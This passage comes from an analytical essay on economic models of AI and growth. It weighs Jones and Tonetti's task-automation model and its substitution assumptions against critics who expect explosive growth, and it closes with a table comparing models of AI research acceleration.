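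Being just above or below the threshold makes little difference for decades. The Jones and Tonetti draft of January 2026 used only one set of numbers, based on past automation in general, and its Φ was above one. Even so, output was only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a February talk, reports that infinite income was then about two centuries away even if machines eventually took over every task. The March draft has a slightly lower Φ, with output 13% above trend by 2060.

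The big change between drafts is the second simulation, which brought a possible explosion forward to about 2060. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows still faster growth, reaching 13% a year by 2040 in the fast case. These results are preliminary. Anyone who cites "4% by 2040" as the model's forecast is using only the slow case from an old draft.

Jones and Tonetti tried versions where machines eventually do everything, where people keep 3% of tasks forever, and where the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When AI continues past automation, the three paths look the same for 75 years. After that, keeping 3% of tasks for people slows growth to the rate at which people improve.

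### Are the human tasks really so hard to automate?

Coey (2026), discussing the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the model convincing as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid progress. Coey's main complaint is that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Research is a single activity that improves all machines at once, and its budget is a fixed share of output. Ideas arrive faster only when the whole economy has more to spend on research, so the model cannot include a company whose AI rapidly improves its own software.

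This is a real omission, and the computer-industry simulation does not fix it. Machines improve faster in that simulation, but AI progress still does not speed up further AI progress. The best reply is that a software loop would change economic growth only if it helped machines take over the remaining tasks. Under the formula above, with a σ of 0.3, infinite progress in cognitive work adds less than a fifth to output as long as people still do the rest. The loop matters a great deal if superhuman AI can quickly design good robots, but much less if robots take decades to build and test.

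Coey also argues that firms would direct research at whatever was holding them back, and that AI could work as a "digital worker" whose numbers grow much faster than the human population. The measured automation rate partly accounts for directed research, because it already includes the effects of past efforts to remove bottlenecks. Firms have always had reasons to automate expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over those tasks. But the rate doesn't include digital workers that could do many new tasks without anyone designing a machine for each. If AI can do that, the automation rate from the past 75 years is the wrong one to use for forecasting.

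The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast simulation. Its author thinks that general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and that σ between human and automated tasks will stop mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. The author agrees that other scarce inputs, such as energy, will still limit growth.

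The model supports the logic of this criticism, since growth explodes in it when machines take over the last human tasks, but the timetable is very demanding. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did about 81% of tasks in 2023 and were taking over roughly 2% of the rest each year. To leave people with only 1% of all tasks by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, around 20 times the historical pace in log terms. The critic extends the trend in METR's time horizons to physical work, but those horizons come mostly from software tasks. Once companies learned how to make the robots, they would also have to manufacture them in large numbers.

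Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast also depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate were half as high, the formula would give a Φ of about 0.6 in the first simulation, and if it were twice as high, Φ would be about 1.8. The data end in 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do much useful work.

Jones offers computers as evidence that abundant machines don't remove bottlenecks by themselves. A phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as someone using computer chips could carry in the early 1970s, yet information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American output since the 1980s because falling prices have offset the growing quantity. This stable share fits a model with complementary tasks, but it doesn't directly show that σ is low. If firms had used computers only for a fixed set of tasks and σ were 0.3, the share should have collapsed.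 It stayed up because firms kept finding new tasks for computers, and the critics expect AI to change how fast that happens.

### Slower research and slower economic effects

Models of AI research and models of the economy can give very different dates without contradicting each other. AI could surpass every human researcher in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, while people still did most building, nursing and repair work. Output would then grow only somewhat faster than before. A low σ between cognitive and physical tasks would delay the economic benefits but not the AI research.

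Scarce chips are different because they can slow the research itself. In the calculation based on Forethought's median values, lowering ρ from 0 to −0.2 increases the time needed for a thousandfold improvement in software from 3 months to 13. The extra ten months would be a long time for a company trying to make its systems safe, but would barely change a forecast of economic growth over decades. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is also almost no help in predicting when AI will be able to do dangerous things.

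Slow economic growth is also poor evidence that AI's risks will arrive slowly. Jones points out that the same weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring forward its harms, because damage to one link can disrupt the whole chain. For example, someone using a very capable AI to hack the financial system wouldn't need robots or a transformed economy.

The two kinds of delay are connected through money. If AI earns little outside software, companies will eventually struggle to pay for more chips, and research that depends on those chips will slow down. But this connection is weak at first, because AI companies' revenue can grow quickly for years while still being a small part of the economy.

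| Model | What it combines | σ | Main result | What poor substitution delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Human and automated tasks, with growing compute | 0.67 | Median of about 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Research, mostly before full automation |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI labour and fixed experimental compute | 1 | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 year | Research, but only if σ is below 1 |
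| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | The same | 1 | Return to research falls by about two thirds, to below 1 | Research |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI speed-ups, compute and training time | Enters through estimated speed-ups | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Research |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Research effort, algorithms and capability | None assumed | About 9% more research effort per ECI point, against a threshold of 15% | Research, by weakening the feedback over time |
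| GATE, 2025 | Tasks across the economy, with investment in AI | 0.61 | Nearly double the output from unlimited cognitive work, by Jones and Tonetti's formula | Economic effects |
| Jones and Tonetti, past automation continues | Tasks across the economy | 0.3 | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Economic effects |
| Jones and Tonetti, economy like computers | The same | 0.3 | Explosive growth around 2060 | Economic effects |
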